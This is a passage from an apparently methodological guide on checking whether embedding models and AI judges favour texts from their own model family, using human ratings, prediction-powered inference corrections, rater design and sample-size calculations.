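People's ratings of how close two texts are in meaning don't depend on the embedding models, so they can settle a question that a crossed design may leave open. In the earlier worked example, generator A led generator B by 0.04 under embedding model A and by 0.01 under embedding model B. If the two families' bonuses can differ, these results fit a real lead of either 0.01 or 0.04. Human ratings on the same scale would show which lead is real, and therefore which embedding model adds the bonus.

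Even with human ratings, a researcher needs an unrelated embedding model for comparison. Without one, a style or length that raises scores under any embedding model can look like a family effect.

### Why a high correlation is not enough

Researchers usually validate a score by calculating its correlation with human ratings, but a high correlation can hide a family effect. Suppose an embedding model reproduces the human ratings exactly, except that it adds 0.05 to every text from its own family. If half the texts come from that family, the two families are equally good, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.10 in each, the correlation is

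1 / √[1 + 0.05² / (4 × 0.10²)] ≈ 0.97

Despite this near-perfect correlation, the embedding model would rank its own family first even if the other family were better by 0.04. A more useful test is whether the gap between score and rating differs by family:

difference = (average score – average rating) for family A – (average score – average rating) for family B

In the example, this is 0.05 – 0 = 0.05.

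Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, found that the same metric score can correspond to different human ratings for different machine translation systems. Scores from the metric XCOMET correlated at 0.65 with expert ratings of individual Chinese-to-English translations. On the experts' scale, where errors subtract points from zero, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to –5.2 for the best system and –10.2 for the worst. XCOMET ranked the worst of the 15 systems 12th. Bias for or against particular systems may not explain all of this. If a metric makes random errors, a score of 0.7 is more likely to be too high for a weak system's translation than for a strong system's. XCOMET underrated the two best systems and overrated the three worst, which is the pattern random errors would produce.

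Research on AI judges is indirect evidence, but it shows why the choice of test matters. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people and a Qwen judge rated the quality of the same analogies. Their ratings correlated at 0.663 overall, and at 0.807 for Qwen's text, 0.604 for Gemma's and 0.502 for Llama's. These correlations don't show that the judge favoured Qwen's text, because they measure how well it ordered each family's texts, not whether it scored them too high. Each family also had only 30 items.

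Agreement rates can also hide bias, because they don't show which model the judge's mistakes favour. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared how often a Gemini judge agreed with people on its own answers and on GPT-5-nano's, and concluded that the judge wasn't merely favouring its own family. But a judge could agree with people on 90% of each model's answers while all its mistakes helped one model and hurt the other.

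Measuring the direction of the errors for each generator avoids this problem. In *ProfBench* (2025), human experts and AI judges graded answers from o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1. For the judge gpt-oss-120b, the bias relative to the experts had a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points across the three generators. Although OpenAI developed both this judge and o3, the judge's bias toward o3 therefore differed from its bias toward either of the others by at most about half a point.

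### Designing the ratings

The rated texts should be a random sample from every generator family, preferably answers to the same prompts. Choosing texts for their high or low scores would select for the embedding model's errors.

Many human checks are too small for this purpose. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used an OpenAI embedding model to measure how well machine rewrites preserved the meaning of the originals. Four of its authors rated 20 pairs of texts on a three-point scale as a "sanity check". That could reveal a gross failure. But if the differences between scores and ratings had a standard deviation of 0.10, the average difference over 20 pairs would have a 95% margin of error of 0.044, about as large as the bonuses in the examples above.

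Raters should not know which model wrote a text. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) told some people they would use a more advanced model than the one they got, and told others they would use a less advanced one. Before using the model, the first group rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the second group rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed but remained after three tasks with the model, although the description had no effect on the quality of the work. Raters also shouldn't see the embedding scores, because they could adjust their ratings to match.

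The question needs as much care as the sample. "How similar are these texts?" leaves each rater to decide what counts. *C-STS* (2023) expresses this as a weighted sum:

similarity = Σ wᵢ × (similarity in aspect i), where the weights wᵢ add up to 1

Two raters can read the same texts correctly and still score their similarity differently. Suppose two product reviews have a similarity of 1 in subject and 0.2 in opinion. A rater who gives the subject 80% of the weight and the opinion 20% scores the pair 0.84, while a rater who reverses those weights scores it 0.36.

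*C-STS* addresses this by naming the aspect to compare, but a vague aspect causes new disagreements. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (Tu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) relabelled part of the C-STS dataset, and the new labels differed from the originals on 55% of the items, partly because the aspects were poorly defined. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) recommends more specific wording, such as "species of animal" instead of "animal". A researcher might ask how similar two survey respondents' satisfaction with a product is, or whether two explanations make the same factual claims.

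*SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely raters can agree when the question is precise. Pairs of comments on student essays were compared on a scale from 0 to 4, with separate guidance on each comment's topic and what it said about that topic. Two raters tried out the guidelines, discussed their disagreements and revised the wording until their agreement stabilized. They then rated 120 pairs independently, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.757.

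This agreement is worth reporting because it limits how well any scorer can do. If two raters' scores have a correlation of r, their average has a reliability of 2r/(1 + r), which is 0.86 here. Even a perfect scorer would correlate with that average at only √0.86, or about 0.93. The best language model reached 0.813 and the best embedding method about 0.67, so human disagreement doesn't explain most of the embedding method's shortfall.

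One rater per text, as in Vera Pichardo's reference ratings, gives no measure of agreement. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025) reports that individual raters were unreliable on average in two text-simplification datasets. Several raters per text reduce this error, but they aren't always the best use of a budget. Let σ(t) be the standard deviation of the real differences between texts and σ(r) that of a single rater's errors. With n texts and m raters for each, the variance of the average is

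[σ(t)² + σ(r)²/m] / n

Suppose σ(t) is 0.08, σ(r) is 0.06 and the budget covers 300 ratings. Three ratings for each of 100 texts give a standard error of 0.0087, while one rating for each of 300 texts gives 0.0058. A sensible compromise is to have several people rate a subset of the texts, to measure how well they agree, and use the remaining ratings on more texts. Every rater should see the same mix of model families, so that a strict rater doesn't make one family look worse.

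### Keeping AI out of the human ratings

If a rater asks a chatbot for the answer, the rating is really another model's score. Suppose a fifth of the ratings counted as human come from a model that gives one family's texts the same 0.05 bonus as the embedding model does. The supposedly human average for that family rises by 0.01, so the measured bonus falls from 0.05 to 0.04.

The risk that participants will answer with AI depends heavily on where researchers recruit them. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey with written answers on two crowdsourcing platforms (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Signs of AI use, especially copying and pasting, appeared in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. None of the 50 Prolific participants asked to avoid AI appeared to use it. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also lowered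 data quality. Ordinary attention checks offer little protection, since language models can pass them.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) says that warnings against AI use may also give participants the idea of using it. Of the 100 surveyed researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of AI use.

Rating a text leaves fewer traces of AI use than writing one, because the participant only clicks on a number. A better signal is whether the participant copies the text to paste it elsewhere. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) prohibited AI use, blocked known browser agents (AI systems that can operate a web page), and flagged participants who selected and copied the posts they were rating. Morabito and colleagues added a button that people couldn't see but automated software could detect. These measures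 can't catch someone who photographs the screen, so it would be useful to have some participants rate texts under supervision for comparison.

### Correcting scores with a small human sample

If people rated every text, the embedding model would be unnecessary. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a small number of human ratings with a large number of automatic scores. For an average, the formula is

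corrected mean = average score on N unrated texts + average of (human rating – score) on n rated texts

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 unrated texts and 100 rated ones from each of two families:

| | Family A | Family B | Gap (A – B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding score | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Human rating minus embedding score | –0.06 | –0.01 | –0.05 |
| Corrected mean | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |

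The whole lead of family A came from the embedding model. If the scores and the differences between ratings and scores both have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of each corrected mean is

√(0.10²/1,000 + 0.10²/100) ≈ 0.0105

The standard error of the gap between the two means is √2 times as large, or 0.0148, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.03. The families could therefore differ by up to 0.03 in either direction. Without the correction, the researcher would have reported an incorrect gap of 0.05 with a narrow margin of 0.009.

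Each family needs its own correction. Pooling the 200 ratings would give both families an average correction of –0.035, which would lower their means equally and leave the false gap of 0.05 in place.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts as if its error rates were the same for both models can make a comparison less accurate. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33.0 points behind. A form of prediction-powered inference with a separate correction for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true difference.

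Mistral Large was barely better than guessing at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and Fiedler advises making weaker claims when a judge is this poor. Gemma 4, a judge related to Gemma 3, also wrongly put Gemma 3 behind, by 11.5 points, so family bias wasn't the problem. Two papers by other researchers, *PRECISE* (2026) and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), apply the method to evaluating rankings.

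Adding automatic scores doesn't always improve on the human ratings alone. In the worked example, if the human ratings also have a standard deviation of 0.10, using only the 200 ratings gives a margin of 0.028 for the gap. That is slightly narrower than the 0.029 from the full calculation, because these standard deviations imply a correlation of only 0.5 between scores and ratings. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the scores an adjustable weight, λ:

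corrected mean = average rating + λ × (average score on unrated texts – average score on rated texts)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the scores. The best value in the example is about 0.45, which reduces the margin to 0.024.

### Putting ratings and cosines on one scale

The worked correction assumes that human ratings and embedding scores are on the same scale. In practice, people might rate similarity from 1 to 5 while the cosines all fall between 0.7 and 1. Converting each rating with (rating – 1)/4 gives both a maximum of 1 but doesn't match their spread. Suppose people rate family A's texts one point higher than family B's, and a one-point difference in rating corresponds to a cosine difference of 0.05. The converted ratings would differ by 0.25, so score minus rating would be 0.20 lower for family A than for family B, as if the embedding model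 were strongly biased against family A.

A researcher can avoid this by converting cosines to the human rating scale with a curve fitted to texts from unrelated generators. Von Däniken and colleagues used isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score never corresponds to a lower rating. The researcher must use the same curve for every model family, because fitting a separate curve to each would remove the bias they want to measure.

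A poor conversion doesn't bias the corrected means, since the human ratings correct its errors too. But those errors can look like a family effect. Running an unrelated embedding model through the same steps helps check for this.

### How many texts do people need to rate?

The number depends on the smallest family difference that the researcher wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of rated texts per family is

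n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences between ratings and scores. With σ = 0.10, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 63 texts per family, and detecting 0.02 takes about 392. A difference of 0.01 would take about 1,570. Doubling σ quadruples all of these numbers, so a small pilot study to estimate it is worthwhile.

Using the same prompts for both families can reduce the number of texts needed. If the embedding model overrates both families' answers to some prompts, the shared error cancels when the researcher compares answers to the same prompt. If the errors for the two families have a correlation of 0.5, the researcher needs about half as many texts.

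When the goal is to compare the families' quality, the embedding scores can also reduce the number of human ratings needed. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for studies with many more unrated texts than rated ones. The best-weighted version of prediction-powered inference reduces the required number of ratings by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between scores and ratings. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the number by about 25%, and the 0.67 that embeddings reached on comments about essays would lower it by about 45%.

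With two model families and three raters per text, a study needs 378 ratings to detect a difference of 0.05 (about 6 hours of work at one minute per rating) and 2,352 to detect 0.02 (about 39 hours). Testing more embedding models doesn't require more ratings, because a researcher can compare the same ratings with each model's scores.

### Two comparisons of embeddings with people

Embeddings and people often disagree even when no generator is involved. In *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026), 115 people made 2,875 choices between two pairs of items, picking the pair whose members were more similar. The items were single words or pictures. The text-only embedding models, tested only on the word comparisons, made the same choice as people 57% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large agreed with people most often.

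The 69% looks less poor given how much people disagreed with each other. Where 11 or more people judged the same comparison, their choices had an average variance of 0.20, which is the variance of a 72-to-28 split. A scorer that always sided with the majority would match at most about 72% of individual choices on those comparisons. For comparisons with 6 to 10 judgments, the limit was about 79%.

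Agreement was lower still on comparisons that few people had judged. Where exactly two people had judged a comparison, they made the same choice 52.8% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056 for these comparisons. Li and colleagues point out that 75.7% of comparisons with more than one judgment had a majority, but this is weak evidence of agreement because an odd number of votes always produces a majority. Most of the comparisons with few judgments probably mixed words and pictures, which may be harder to compare than words alone.

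An unrelated embedding model can also miss differences that matter to experts. In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*, Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus to identify themes in interviews with 24 patients, which human researchers had already analysed. They compared the theme summaries using Qwen3-Embedding-8B, partly because its developer had made none of the three models. The average cosine similarity was 0.529 between themes from different language models and 0.518 between human and machine themes, a difference of only 0.011.

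People saw larger differences. Four experts rated each analysis from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as credibility and grounding in the interviews. In a separate test, 115 non-experts rated how well each theme's title matched its description.

| | Human | Gemini | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average rating | 4.56 | 4.21 | 3.68 | 2.65 |
| Lay raters' average rating | 3.95 | 4.06 | 4.17 | 3.68 |
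| Share of the human themes covered | – | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| Length in words | 2,031 | 681 | 412 | 220 |

These results are compatible because they come from measuring different things. The experts judged whether an analysis was faithful to the interviews, which the embedding model never processed. The cosines are also averages over all 132 pairs formed by Claude's 11 themes and the researchers' 12, so several close matches would barely change the average. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues avoid this problem by matching each comment with at most one counterpart, choosing the set of matches with the highest total similarity.

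The expert ratings have weaknesses too. Two of the four experts had written the human analysis and knew which one it was. The experts also rated every longer analysis above every shorter one, so they may have rewarded detail as well as accuracy. They agreed least about the human analysis, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55, mainly because some gave it 4s where others gave it 5s.

Choosing Qwen's embedding model made a family effect unlikely, but the study can't show whether a related embedding model would have given different results. Embedding the same summaries with OpenAI's and Google's models would test that.

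### When people disagree or prefer a style

Even careful raters disagree somewhat about meaning. In *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), 15 language researchers compared "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" with "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe", and their ratings ranged from 0 to 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The average of 1.7 doesn't show that they disagreed about whether shared words or the roles of man and dog matter more. In a larger set of Chinese sentence pairs, four trained raters differed substantially on about 40%, though the study deliberately included many ambiguous pairs.

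This matters less for measuring a family effect than for scoring individual texts. If the same people rate both families, their disagreements mostly add random variation, which a larger sample reduces. A preference that most raters share is more serious, because it doesn't average out. Suppose a fluent style raises one family's embedding scores by 0.05 and its human ratings by 0.02. The comparison would then show a bias of only 0.03. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues has the same limitation, since it assumes that human ratings are unbiased.

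People seem to be less susceptible to style than AI judges are. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters found little difference in quality between human and machine stories, while an AI judge gave every machine story a perfect score on several measures. Neither the raters nor the AI judge was told who had written the stories. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), making answers wordier or changing their tone moved people's average ratings by less than 0.30 points from the neutral value of 3. But 0.30 points is 7.5% of the range on a scale from 1 to 5, so even a smaller effect could mask a family bonus of 0.05 or be mistaken for one.

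Asking about meaning instead of quality should reduce the influence of style. Another option is pairwise comparison, in which people see a reference and two answers, one from each family, and choose the answer closer in meaning to the reference. An embedding model makes the same choice by comparing each answer's cosine similarity to the reference. Pairwise comparison removes the need for a common scale, so it no longer matters how strict or lenient each rater is. The low agreement in *Aligned Machine* shows that this method doesn't guarantee consistent answers, but many of its participants had to compare pairs of unrelated items. A shared reference should make the choice easier.

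The disadvantage is that a choice doesn't record how much closer one answer is, so small biases take many comparisons to detect. Suppose people choose family A's answer 50% of the time, a related embedding model chooses it 60% of the time, and the two disagree on 30% of comparisons. An 80% chance of detecting this shift takes

(0.30 – 0.10²) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 227

comparisons, each with a different prompt.
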